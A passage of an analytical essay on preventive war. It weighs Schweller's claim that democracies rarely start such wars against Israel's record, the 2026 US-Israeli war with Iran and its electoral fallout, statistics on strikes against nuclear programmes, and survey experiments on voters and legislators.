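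There may have been an alternative to war. Some analysts thought Iran was using its enriched uranium as a bargaining chip and would have diluted or exported the most dangerous part of it in return for sanctions relief. Fearon thought this kind of deal could avert a preventive war. If Iran was ready to make one, either the United States and Israel did not believe the offer or they wanted more than a halt to the nuclear programme.

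The invasion of Iraq is therefore the clearer American example of preventive war. Without the preventive motive, Israel probably would not have attacked Iran in 2026, but it is hard to say whether Trump would have acted differently.

### The war by December 2026

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. The strait had carried a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas, and fuel prices rose worldwide. A ceasefire in April and an agreement in June both failed to hold. According to The Vindicator's *Trump says no to new Iran attack by Israel* (2026), the United States had restored some traffic through the strait by the end of November, at heavy cost, but ships were still coming under attack. *Live updates*, by Pavithran, Menon and Lacsina, reports that in early December Saudi Arabia intercepted a Houthi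 missile fired at its capital.

The war has killed or injured thousands of soldiers and civilians, and by November the Pentagon put the U.S. military cost at $48.3 billion. The Islamic Republic survived, and Khamenei's son succeeded him. In July, Shuker and Milburn (2026) judged in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. In November, Schmitt (2026) wrote in *The Iran War* that the United States had won nearly every battle but was losing the war.

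This outcome supports Fuerst's objection that relative strength is a poor measure of a war's burden. Iran was much weaker than the United States but could impose large costs on American consumers by blocking a strait. The twelve-day war of 2025 had given them little reason to expect such costs. The restraint Schweller describes therefore also fails when a government and its voters underestimate a war's burden.

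### The American midterms

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance attributed the result to the war, while Trump said he would "do it again". In a CBS exit poll, most voters, including about a quarter of Republicans, called the attack on Iran the wrong decision.

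It is much harder to say how many votes the war changed. ABC's poll found that 34% of voters considered it "crucial" to their choice. *Why Voters Backed Democrats in Midterm Blowout* (Mitchell, 2026) reports 74% in an NBC exit poll, with this group voting Democratic by 62% to 35%. The gap is too wide to be chance, so the two polls probably worded the question or grouped the answers differently. Neither figure measures the war's effect, because many voters who called it crucial would have voted for the Democrats anyway.

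There were other reasons for the defeat. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump, and CBS News (2026) found that economic issues had hurt the Republicans. Those economic issues overlap with the war, which had raised the price of fuel and many other goods. Voters who were angry about prices may have been punishing the attack on Iran even if they didn't mention it.

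The war very probably lost the Republicans votes, but the polls do not show whether voters objected to an unprovoked attack or to an expensive failure. The penalty also fell mostly on Republicans other than Trump, who was not on the ballot and cannot run for a third term. He therefore had less to fear from voters than Bush did in 2002 or Begin in 1981.

### Israel's election

Israelis voted on 27 October in their first general election since the Hamas attack of 2023. Netanyahu's bloc won 53 of the 120 seats in the Knesset, down from a peak of 68 in the previous parliament, according to PBS News' *Netanyahu's party claims Israeli election 'stolen' as results show him losing majority* (2026). Netanyahu stayed in office as caretaker while the parties negotiated.

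This defeat was probably not a verdict on the war with Iran. Scheer, Ayyub and Obeid (2026) reported in *Netanyahu survives another day with unexpectedly clear backing of Israeli Jews*, the morning after the vote, that a clear majority of Jewish Israelis had supported him. Netanyahu blamed the votes of Arab citizens and claimed, contentiously, that a foreign country had meddled to raise their turnout (CBS News, *What next as Netanyahu's party claims Israel's election was stolen?*, 2026).

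The attack on Iran in June 2025 had divided Israelis in a similar way, with most Jews in favour and most Arabs against. But Arab citizens had many other reasons to oppose Netanyahu, so we can't conclude that they were voting about Iran. Israelis of all kinds were also judging him on the failures of October 2023, the war in Gaza and his corruption trial. There is no good evidence of how far the Iran war moved votes in either direction. Netanyahu seems to have thought it helped him. *Netanyahu vows to confront Iran threat alongside Trump* (Levinsohn, 2026) reports that on election night he praised Israel's military achievements and said that the fight against Iran was far from over.

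### Netanyahu's request for another attack

In November Netanyahu spent weeks asking Trump to approve a new Israeli attack on Iran, according to a regional security official quoted in The Vindicator. A diplomat said Israel had offered to attack alone but wanted American help against any retaliation. The security official thought Israel was "a step away" from attacking in the last days of the month. The Trump administration discouraged an attack, and Israel held back.

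The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump blocked Netanyahu's request to launch Israeli strike on Iran* reports that both officials spoke anonymously and that Netanyahu's office called the account "fake news". But Trump's public remarks support the main point. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump opposes renewed strikes on Iran before Israel forms stable government*, he said on 29 November that Israel needed to settle who was in its government before any strike, and he also doubted Netanyahu's claim that Iran was developing chemical weapons.

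Electoral politics gave Trump and Netanyahu opposite incentives. Trump would soon face a hostile Congress, after an election that his opponents had won while campaigning against the war. Netanyahu had lost his majority, and another round of fighting might have let him form an emergency government and stay in office. Fear of losing office may have been one of his reasons to attack, as it may have been one of Begin's in 1981.

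Foreign governments, as well as American voters, restrained Trump. Gulf allies lobbied against an attack, and so did European governments, which feared that energy prices would rise over the winter. But Trump's refusal was not firm. By about 4 December he was saying that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

### When voters punish a war

In the United States in 2003 and 2026, as in Israel in 1982, a democratic government found it easy to start a war, and the political punishment came months or years later, after the war had gone badly. Begin and Bush found it easy because they had broad support at the beginning, and Trump because he did not ask Congress. If the pattern holds more widely, voters do little to prevent an attack on a weaker state, and they punish leaders more for a bad result than for the decision to attack.

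The two-period example of preventive war shows how much this weakens the restraint. War was worth 1.5 to the declining state and peace 1.3, so a penalty of 0.3 for starting an unprovoked war was enough to keep the peace. Suppose voters impose that penalty only if the government loses. Since the government has a 0.8 chance of winning, it expects a penalty of only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. War is then worth 1.44, and the government attacks. To prevent this, voters would have to punish a defeat by more than 1.0, the value of everything at stake in one period. Leaders who overrate their chances of winning will expect an even smaller penalty.

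A late punishment can still affect the next decision. The failure to find weapons in Iraq helped persuade Bush not to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007, and the midterm defeat probably made Trump more cautious in November 2026. But such lessons may not last. Trump called the invasion of Iraq a mistake when he first ran for president, and ten years later he ordered the attack on Iran.

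## What statistics and survey experiments show

The claim that democracies start preventive wars less often than other states in the same position is probabilistic, so testing it requires many cases. Political scientists have compiled statistics on past attacks and power shifts. They have also run experiments on voters and legislators, which can show whether public opinion restrains democracies but cannot measure how often democracies attack.

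### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A state that attacks another's nuclear programme in peacetime usually has a preventive motive. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled data on every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They found that either was more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, or if the state with the programme was highly autocratic.

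The cases are few. In his later survey, which runs past 2007, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks, beginning with a failed British commando raid in 1942 on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Many, such as Iraq's repeated bombing of an Iranian power plant in the 1980s, took place during wars that were already under way.

With so few events, even the strongest results are imprecise. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for a history of violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. Another team later reran their data and code and got the same figures. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict almost certainly matters, but the high estimate of its effect is about five times the low one.

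The finding about autocratic targets may partly reflect which states had hostile neighbours. Every non-nuclear state that was attacked was a non-democracy, although Australia, Britain, France and India all considered or built a bomb. Fuhrmann argues that legislatures and courts make democracies more predictable, so their weapons seem less threatening. But Britain, France and Australia had no hostile neighbour that was likely to bomb them. Israel and India did, and both came closer to being attacked. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona during the 1967 crisis, and Pakistan considered striking Indian facilities in 1984.

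None of the three conditions concerns the attacker's own government. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter states. This finding is hard to reconcile with individual cases. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". Israeli ministers who blocked an attack on Iran feared Israel's likely losses.

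The way researchers count cases may partly explain why the findings conflict. A government that plans an attack and then drops it for fear of retaliation still counts as having seriously considered one. Statistics on which states consider attacking therefore cannot show why some decided not to, and there are too few actual attacks to show it reliably.

### From considering an attack to carrying it out

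If democracy restrains governments, democracies that consider an attack should carry it out less often than other states do. The table sorts the cases in Fuhrmann's survey by the regime type of the state that attacked or considered attacking, and adds the attacks on Iran since 2025. It leaves out attacks by states already at war with their target and a Libyan plan to retaliate for Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq.

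| Regime | Attacked | Considered attacking but did not |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Israel: Iraq (1981), Syria (2007), Iran (2025, 2026). United States: Iraq (1993, 1998), Iran (2025, 2026) | United States: Soviet Union (1950s), China (1960s), North Korea (1994). South Korea: North Korea (1991). India: Pakistan (1980s) |
| Non-democracy | None | Egypt: Israel (1967). Soviet Union: China (1969), South Africa (1970s). Pakistan: India (1984) |

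Democracies attacked in five of ten pairs of states, and non-democracies in none of four. If regime type made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that democracies carried out all five attacks. The table therefore does not prove that democracies are more willing to strike, but it gives no support to the view that they are less willing.

Israel and the United States account for all five pairs in which a democracy attacked, although Britain joined the American bombing of Iraq in 1998. Without Israel, democracies attacked in two of seven pairs, and both times the United States was bombing a much weaker state. The 1993 strike was also partly punishment for Iraq's obstructing the inspections it had to accept after the Gulf War. If Israel and the United States are unusual democracies, the table is little guide to the rest.

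Whether a state attacks another's nuclear programme depends on ability as well as willingness. Few states can destroy a well-defended plant in another country, and several of the autocracies looked for help. The Soviet Union asked the United States to join it against South Africa's programme, but the Americans did not respond positively. Egypt may have been counting on Soviet help against Dimona. Democracies looked for partners too, as Kennedy did against China, but Israel and the United States have had air forces that could carry out such an attack alone.

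The results also depend on what counts as an attack. Horschig (2024), in *Replication Data for Turning a Blind Eye*, compiled preventive operations against nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and found that assassinations were the most common kind, followed by airstrikes and sabotage. Including covert operations adds cases like Israel's 1979 bombing of the French factory that was building Iraq's reactor. Such operations require much less public consent than an air raid, let alone a war.

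The table covers strikes, while the probabilistic claim is about wars. In some of these cases, however, governments accepted the risk of war. William Perry, the American defense secretary during the 1994 North Korean crisis, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme.

### Power shifts and war

Other studies have looked at power shifts of every kind. Douglas Lemke's *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003) found little evidence that the preventive motive is a general cause of war. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) found more support for the idea. Bell and Johnson forecast how the balance of power between two states would change, instead of relying on changes that had already happened, and found that a larger expected shift made war more likely. Their method is closer to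 the theory, in which a declining state acts on the shift it expects.

These studies mainly test whether power shifts cause war, not whether democracies respond to them differently. They also rely on broad measures of national strength, which, as Levy points out, mostly miss sudden jumps. The standard index combines a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel output, military spending and military personnel. Egypt's purchase of Soviet weapons in 1955 would hardly have changed its score, and an Iraqi nuclear bomb would not have changed Iraq's at all. A study using this index would treat Israel's attacks in 1956 and 1981 as cases with little or no power shift to prevent.

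A direct test of whether regime type affects preventive war would need many cases. If non-democracies responded to 10% of serious adverse shifts with a preventive war and democracies to only 5%, a researcher would need about 430 shifts for each type of regime to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The shifts would also have to be independent, unlike Israel's repeated confrontations with the same few neighbours. History may not contain enough cases to show that democracies are moderately more restrained, so a study that finds no difference is weak evidence that there is none.

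### Decisions that leave no trace

The cases researchers can count are also a biased sample. American discussions about attacking China became public because the United States declassified the documents. Autocracies open fewer archives, so they have probably considered many attacks that outsiders don't know about. That would make the share they carried out even harder to estimate than it appears from the table.

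A prime minister who knows that the cabinet will refuse an attack may never propose one, which leaves no record of the cabinet's restraining effect. Historians may then be unable to tell this case from one in which the prime minister never wanted to attack. They know about the 1955 vote against invading Gaza and the divided cabinet of 2012 only because Ben-Gurion and Netanyahu tried to win a majority and failed.

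The rising state's behaviour can also hide a democracy's restraint. If its leaders think that a democracy will hesitate, they may arm faster or bargain harder than they would against a dictator. Democracies would then face worse threats, and might attack as often as autocracies despite being more reluctant. Conversely, a ruthless state may have a peaceful record because its neighbours give up their weapons programmes for fear of being attacked.

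Timing also makes it hard to compare regimes. A state watching a rival's nuclear programme has reason to wait until a bomb seems close, so its decision depends on how far the programme has advanced and what its intelligence agencies believe about it. Two states can face the same rival and act differently because their agencies disagree. American and Israeli estimates of Iraq's and Iran's progress differed widely, and researchers who ignore such differences may attribute a state's restraint to democracy when it came from an estimate that the bomb was further off.

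### Which countries voters would attack

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what each respondent is told. For *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Tomz and Weeks surveyed about 760 adults in Britain and 1,270 in the United States. Respondents read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and had refused to stop, then said whether they would favour attacking its nuclear sites. The researchers randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, whether it was a military ally and how much it traded with the respondent's country.

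| Respondents | Favoured a strike on a non-democracy | Favoured a strike on a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 34% | 21% | 13 points |
| American | 53% | 42% | 11 points |

Respondents saw a democracy as less threatening and thought it more immoral to attack one. Their expectations about the strike's cost or chance of success explained much less of the difference.

This is good evidence that voters have a moral objection to preventive attack, as Schweller thought, but the objection depends on the target. It fits his prediction that a declining democracy will accommodate another democracy, but fits less well with his prediction that a democracy will respond to a rising autocracy only by forming alliances or arming itself, since about half of the Americans surveyed favored bombing one.

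Support for a preventive strike also differed by about 20 points between the British and American publics, whether or not the target was a democracy. This gap was larger than the effect of the target's regime. Both countries are long-established democracies, so democracy by itself does not determine how willing voters are to support such a strike.

The scenario probably made an attack look more attractive than a real one would. Respondents learned that a strike could stop the country from getting the bomb, but not how many casualties to expect. Support for invading Iraq had dropped sharply when pollsters mentioned heavy American casualties. The experiment also asked about a strike rather than a war.

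Respondents told only that a country is not a democracy may have imagined a particular region, religion or race, and scholars disagree about how much of the effect is due to prejudice. The cause may not matter much for predicting whether voters would support an attack, but it matters a great deal for the argument that their restraint comes from democratic values.

Bell and Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, ran a large survey experiment in China and found the same reluctance to attack democracies there as in Western democracies. If publics under both kinds of regime have similar preferences, democracy can restrain war only by making leaders pay more attention to what the public wants.

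### Whether politicians listen

Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested this on Israeli politicians. They contacted 288 current and former members of the Knesset in 2015, and 87 responded (*Supplementary Information*). About three-quarters of the respondents were former members, and 43% had been ministers or deputy ministers. Left-wing politicians were overrepresented, while religious and Arab parties were underrepresented.

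Each politician read that ten armed terrorists had come through a tunnel from Lebanon to take hostages, that soldiers had been wounded, and that some attackers had escaped. In the scenario, the government was considering an attack on the terrorists' bases in Lebanon. Security officials disagreed about the attack, and those against it warned of casualties, retaliation against Israeli cities and a wider war. In half of the scenarios, more than 75% of voters wanted the attack and citizens were demonstrating for it, while in the other half more than 75% opposed it and citizens were demonstrating against it.

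The politicians were more willing to attack when the public was in favour. With 87 respondents in two groups, a difference in support would have to be roughly 20 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance, so the true effect is likely to be substantial, although small samples tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The experiment may also understate the effect, because most of the respondents no longer had a seat to lose.

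The level of opposition in the scenario was realistic, since about as many Israelis opposed bombing Iran without allies in two of the 2012 polls. The experiment suggests that such opposition could have made some politicians more cautious, so public opinion may have mattered more than the record of the cabinet's debates shows. But the attack in the scenario was a reprisal for a raid, so the experiment shows that public opinion affects decisions about force in general, not that Israeli politicians or voters object to preventive attacks.

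*Atomic Responsiveness* comes closer to the case of an unprovoked attack. It describes an experiment in which British members of parliament and British and American officials considered whether to use nuclear weapons. High public support made them noticeably more willing to endorse using such weapons first against a state that had none, but it had less effect on whether they would retaliate for a nuclear attack. Politicians may need the public's approval most when the enemy has not struck first, as Schweller's argument requires. But these politicians and officials also became more willing to strike first once they had that approval.

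Voters influence policy both by choosing leaders and by pressuring them. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo asked Israelis and Americans to choose between imaginary parties or candidates with randomly assigned policies and backgrounds. Security policy affected their choices as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than a leader's gender or experience. The Israeli respondents first had to say how the two parties differed, so they were better informed than many real voters. The result still suggests that voters can make a preventive attack more or less likely years in advance by electing a hawk or a dove.

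### When voters want an attack

The politicians in the Knesset survey also expected a government to suffer serious political damage if it started a war that the public strongly opposed, or refused to start one that the public strongly supported. Schweller's argument is about the damage from starting an unpopular war, but refusing to start a popular one can also hurt a government.

In the two-period example of preventive war, a declining state with a 0.6 chance of winning now would wait, because war is worth 1.1 to it and peace 1.3. If its voters want the rival's programme destroyed and would punish the government by 0.3 for doing nothing, peace is worth only 1.0 and the government attacks. An autocrat who could ignore public opinion would still wait.

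Eshkol faced this kind of pressure in 1967, when much of the public was impatient for war. Public opinion can also follow the government's decision. Before the 2026 attack on Iran, an Israel Democracy Institute survey found that 44% of Israelis wanted Israel to take a direct part in an American attack, while 50% wanted it to fight only if Iran attacked Israel. Once the operation began, 93% of Jewish Israelis and 26% of Arab Israelis supported it, a split similar to that of June 2025. A leader who expects support to rise once fighting starts has less reason to hold back because the public is hesitant.

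## How far Israel's record counts against the claim

The table lists Israel's main decisions for and against attacking between 1955 and 2026, with three American decisions for comparison.

| Case | Preventive motive | Outcome | Target's strength | Who decided | Restraint observed | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza Strip, 1955 | Weak; before Egypt's arms deal | No attack | Weaker | Cabinet | Sharett's majority | Ben-Gurion later removed Sharett |
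| Egypt, 1956 | Strong, among others | War | Weaker but rising | Ben-Gurion, then the cabinet | Two ministers voted against | Ruling party gained seats |
| Egypt, Syria and Jordan, 1967 | Mixed with preemption | War | Large armies, but Israel expected to win | Cabinet | Delay, mainly under American pressure | Little credit for Eshkol |
| Iraq, 1981 | Clear | Strike | Weaker, at war with Iran | Begin and the cabinet | Postponement | Begin narrowly re-elected |
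| PLO in Lebanon, 1982 | One of several | War | Much weaker | Cabinet; Sharon went further | Almost none at first | Sharon lost his ministry; Begin resigned |
| Syria, 2007 | Clear | Strike | Weaker, but able to retaliate | Security cabinet | Argument over method and date | None visible |
| Iran, 2010–2012 | Strong | No attack | Distant, with strong allies | Senior ministers | Ministers, security chiefs and the United States | Netanyahu stayed in office |
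| Iran, June 2025 | Strong | Twelve-day war, probably below the usual threshold | Weakened | Security cabinet | Almost none | Small rise in support |
| Iran, 2026 (with the United States) | Strong for Israel, thin for the United States | War | Weakened | Netanyahu and Trump | No vote in Congress | Both leaders' parties lost ground, partly for other reasons |
| Soviet Union, 1945–1954 (United States) | Strong | No attack | Comparable | Truman, Eisenhower | Moral objections and military limits | None |
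| China, 1963–1964 (United States) | Modest | No attack | Much weaker | Kennedy, Johnson | Fear of escalation; no partner | None |
| Iraq, 2003 (United States) | Strong, among others | War | Much weaker | Bush and Congress | A minority in Congress | Bush re-elected; his party lost Congress in 2006 |

Israel attacked in seven of its nine cases. The 1956 war is the best-documented case in which a strong preventive motive led to fighting above the usual threshold for a war.

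Defenders of Schweller's claim can reply that Israel is a small state that attacked weaker ones, that it is an unusual democracy, or that most of its attacks were limited strikes. Each reply is fair if it follows from the original theory, but a reply added only to explain away Israel's record makes the theory harder to refute and less informative.

### Small state, weak targets

From the start, the theory applied only to strong opponents. In a note to *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller connects this limit to the economist Anthony Downs, who treated governments as choosing policies for the votes they would win or lose. An elected government loses few votes over an easy war, so it has little to fear from starting one.

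This reply fully protects the great-power claim, since none of Israel's wars was between great powers, but it leaves few cases that could count against the claim. Since 1900, the four clearest cases of a democratic great power facing a rising autocracy of similar strength are Britain before 1914, Britain in the 1930s, France in the 1930s, and the United States after 1945. None of them started a preventive war, as the claim predicts. But if non-democracies start a preventive war in one such case out of ten, and democracies behave no differently, there is a 66% chance that none of the four would have attacked. Even at a rate of one in three, the chance is 20%, so this record would not be surprising if the claim were false.

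States of equal strength also have a reason to avoid preventive war that is unrelated to regime type. In the two-period example, a declining state with an even chance of winning values war now at 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9. Peace is always worth at least 1.0, so the state stays at peace even if its leaders face no political penalty. With ten periods and a chance of winning that will fall from 0.5 to 0.1, however, war is worth more than peace (4.9 against 1.8). The great-power claim is therefore substantial only for equals that expect a deep and lasting decline. The United States in 1950 is probably the one democracy that clearly fits, and its restraint had both moral and military causes.

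"Comparable strength" is also vague. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1950. If it had attacked and won easily, a defender of the claim could have said afterwards that the two had never been comparable in strength. To be testable, the claim needs a measure of strength fixed in advance.

Another difficulty in Israel's cases is that an attacker can work to make its target weak. Ben-Gurion secured French and British help before he agreed to fight Egypt, and Israel weakened both Hezbollah and Iran's air defences before the war of June 2025. A government that fears heavy losses may look for ways to reduce them, and a theory that exempts wars against weak targets will then exempt the wars in which the government succeeded.

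### Is Israel an unusual democracy?

Schweller's argument that constant danger had made Israel resemble an authoritarian state also appeared in the 1992 article, but there he used it to explain attacks that the theory had trouble with and did not derive it from the theory. His definition of democracy did not include militarisation either. In his notes, he added legal rights and economic freedom to the usual test of political freedom, and reported that this did not change how he classified any state.

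Israel did have the features Schweller had in mind. Most Jewish Israelis, women as well as men, are liable for conscription, and military spending took about half the national budget in the decade around the 1973 war. Until 1966 most Arab citizens lived under military government and needed permits to travel, although they could vote. It is less clear that these features should make a country readier to attack, because conscription and heavy military spending put the burden of war on ordinary voters, which Schweller expected to restrain a democracy. If a conscript army makes voters cautious in other democracies, he needed to explain why it made Israelis less cautious.

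Military government is a better argument for treating the early cases separately, because it limited the freedom of a minority that had reason to oppose a war with Egypt. But it ended before the 1967 war, so it cannot explain any of the later attacks.

If danger weakens restraint, as the defence holds, Israel should also have been least restrained when it felt most threatened. But Israel held back in late 1955, when alarm over Egypt's new weapons was at its height, and again in 2012. It attacked in 1956 and 2025, after its military position had improved. Danger may have weakened moral objections over the decades, but it does not explain when Israel attacked.

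### How researchers have rated it

Most comparative scholars have counted Israel as a democracy. *How the Israeli Regime Is Classified?*, a review of the dispute, notes that the political scientist Arend Lijphart listed it in 1984 among the "clear and unquestionable" cases. Critics have called Israel an "ethnocracy", meaning a state that serves one ethnic group, or a hybrid regime. The classification depends largely on how democracy is defined and which territory is included. Scholars who consider only Israel within its 1949 borders usually call it a democracy or a partial one, while those who include the West Bank and Gaza do not.

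Schweller's argument applies where the people who would fight and pay for a war can remove the government. Palestinians in the occupied territories could not vote, but Israel did not conscript them either. Their exclusion is a serious objection to calling the whole system democratic, yet it does not explain why Israeli voters, who did fight and pay for the wars, failed to restrain their leaders.

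The same review describes an older criticism that fits the theory better. In 1977 the sociologist Shapira argued that democracy was merely formal even among Jewish Israelis, because a closed elite held power without real competition. This supports Schweller's remark about the absence of party politics. It may apply to 1956, but not to 1981, when Begin faced a close election.

Polity, an American data series, is one of two research projects that have scored Israel over long periods. It rates states from −10 to 10 and treats 6 or more as democratic. *Israel*, a student essay (Mapes 2018), reports that Polity's coders rated the country's political competition most favourably from 1948 to 1966, lowered the rating after the 1967 war, and lowered it again for 1981 because of that year's tense and violent election. If so, the 1956 war fell in the period with the best rating, and both reductions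 reflect events that came after Israel had attacked.

Polity's overall scores are less consistent. Israel has a 9 for 1992 in one version of the data and a 10 in a study published in 2008, but only a 6 for 2018. Changes in Israel may explain part of this, but the coders probably also reassessed earlier years. Israel counts as a democracy in all of these versions.

V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks thousands of experts to rate countries. It distinguishes electoral democracies, which hold free and fair multiparty elections, from liberal democracies, which also have strong courts, legislatures and civil liberties. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2024 that V-Dem had moved Israel out of the liberal group for the first time in 50 years, citing less transparent and predictable laws and the government's attacks on the judiciary. Israel was therefore a liberal democracy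 by this measure when it attacked in 1981, 1982 and 2007, but the 50-year period does not cover 1956 or 1967.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest scores, which cover 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, Israel scored 0.59 and ranked 48th. Denmark came first with 0.88, and Iran scored 0.10. The United States ranked just below Israel with 0.57, a difference well within the margin of error, and lost its own status as a liberal democracy that year. In *Israel*, Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives the country 73 points out of 100 and the status "Free".

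The downgrades offer a new defence of Schweller's claim, because by V-Dem's measure no liberal democracy attacked Iran in 2025 or 2026. This defence has some force for the United States, since a democracy can lose the institutions that are supposed to restrain it and still hold free elections. Nord and colleagues found that legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, to their lowest level in over a century. Trump then went to war without asking Congress.

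The argument is weaker for Israel. Reichman University's *The Front No One Is Stopping* finds that Israeli democracy has declined faster and further than the global trend. But the reasons V-Dem gave in 2024 for downgrading Israel concerned laws and judges, and Israeli judges do not decide on war. The ministers who could have rejected the June 2025 attack reportedly voted for it unanimously, and opposition leaders who were free to object supported it. The downgrade also came too late to explain the wars and strikes of the previous seven decades, or the American invasion of Iraq.

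### How typical is it?

Israel uses force more often than other democracies. In *Are Some Democracies More Dangerous Than Others?*, Minnich counted the disputes from 1945 to 1992 that each of 29 democracies began and in which it used force. Israel had the most with 30, followed by the United States with 25, India with 24, France with 15 and Britain with 12. Sweden, Switzerland and Japan had none. These figures cover force for any purpose, so they do not measure preventive attacks. But the United States and India, two very different democracies, are close behind Israel, so it is hard to see why Israel should be excluded as too unusual if they are not.

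Minnich also offers an explanation that does not depend on danger. He found that democracies started more disputes when broad coalitions governed and the opposition in parliament was weak. He reasons that coalition partners share responsibility for a decision and so have little to gain by blocking it, while a strong opposition can benefit from exposing a failure. Israel has always had coalition governments. In 1967 a government of national unity went to war, and in 1982 and 2025 the main opposition leaders initially supported the attack.

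Israel is not a fully independent test of this idea, because it accounts for more than one in six of the forceful disputes in the data and probably helped to produce the result. The events of 2012 also fit the idea poorly. Netanyahu's coalition had several parties, but three of the four senior ministers who opposed bombing Iran belonged to his own party. The outcome depended on whether individual ministers were willing to refuse him.

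Israel has also become more like other democracies in some respects, which gives another test of Schweller's explanation. *Becoming a Normal Democracy* (Caverley 2011) points to lower threat, more liberal attitudes, greater economic inequality and a more professional army. On Schweller's account, these changes should have restored some of the missing restraint. Caverley expects them to weaken restraint instead, for a reason that is also relevant to Israel's preference for strikes.

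### Why a democracy might prefer strikes

Schweller adopted the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths in his original article, so his claim excluded small strikes from the start. His argument also predicts such strikes. If voters object to conscription, taxes and deaths, a government that fears a rival's growing power will look for a way to stop that growth that requires little of any of them.

The same reasoning weakens the hope that democracy brings peace, because a government that must avoid wars with heavy losses has a stronger reason than a dictator to acquire the means of fighting with few losses. Caverley develops this into a theory in which a state can partly substitute expensive equipment for soldiers. Wealthier citizens pay a larger share of the taxes that buy aircraft and missiles, and such weapons keep conscripts out of danger. The voter with a middling income therefore gets the benefits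 of military force while paying less and risking less, and will support using it more often, even where it works badly. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost.

Caverley's case is Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah. The government announced ambitious aims but relied heavily on firepower, although a large ground operation would have been more likely to achieve them. Caverley argues that civilian leaders understood this trade-off and were more sensitive than the army to public opinion. The war was not preventive, and one badly run campaign could have other explanations. But his argument also fits June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran, a country of about 90 million people, mainly with aircraft, drones and missiles, and did not launch a ground invasion.

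If Caverley is right, the burden of war on voters can fall without any change in their attitude to it. Schweller's mechanism would still prevent wars that need large armies, but it would prevent fewer attacks as technology improved.

This defence does not work for 1956. Israel lost about 170 soldiers out of a population of some 1.9 million, equivalent to about 30,000 deaths in the United States today, and Ben-Gurion had feared much worse.

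### The size of the decline

Other scholars explain preventive war with little or no reference to democracy. If their explanations account for both Israel's attacks and its cases of restraint, regime type may not be needed to explain its record.

Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that a state with the strongest army is most dangerous when it expects a deep decline that it cannot reverse. He distinguished military power from economic power and potential power, which includes population and natural resources. A state that leads only in military power has the most to fear, because it lacks the economic and potential power to regain that lead once it loses it.

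This describes Israel well. Egypt had more than ten times Israel's population in 1956, and Iran has about nine times its population today. The theory also explains American restraint after 1945. The United States had the atomic bomb and the larger economy, so it could expect to remain strong after the Soviet Union built its own bombs.

Copeland wrote about major wars between great powers, so applying his theory to Israel stretches it. A bigger problem is that population and resources change slowly. They may explain why Israeli governments have worried about decline for 70 years, but they cannot explain why Israel attacked Iran in 2025 and not in 2012, when Barak was already warning that the opportunity would soon be gone.

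### Whether the rival can hide it

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, notes that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm. A rival that expects the declining state to detect its arming and attack has no reason to try. War becomes likely when the rival might finish arming in secret. The declining state may then attack on uncertain evidence, possibly against a country that was not arming. The paper applies this argument to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

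The secrecy explanation fits several other cases. Syria hid its reactor, and Israel destroyed it within months of identifying it. In 2012 inspectors were still reporting regularly on Iran's enrichment, so Israel and the United States could hope for some warning if Iran moved towards a bomb. By February 2026 the inspectors could no longer check Iran's enriched uranium.

The cases of 1956 and 1981 fit the secrecy explanation less well. Nasser publicly announced his arms deal, and French technicians and international inspectors had access to Iraq's reactor. Neither country gave up its plans, and Israel attacked both. Egypt may have doubted that Israel could bear the losses of a war, which was reasonable before France and Britain offered help. This is consistent with Debs and Monteiro's argument, in which the threat of attack deters a rival only if the expected shift in power is large compared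 with the losses from war. The size of the shift relative to those losses seems to explain more of Israel's record than secrecy does.

### What leaders believe

In *All Options on the Table* (2021), Rachel Whitlark explained decisions about preventive attack by the beliefs of individual leaders. She argued that leaders differ in how dangerous they think the spread of nuclear weapons is and in whether they think a particular enemy can be deterred. They form these beliefs before taking office, and those who see more danger and doubt deterrence are more likely to consider a preventive attack. Kennedy was more alarmed than Johnson by the prospect of a Chinese bomb, and he explored military options more seriously.

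Leaders' beliefs clearly mattered in 1981, when Begin and Peres disagreed about the same reactor. Whitlark's theory is about nuclear weapons, but beliefs also mattered in 1955 and 1956, since Sharett's removal made the war easier to start.

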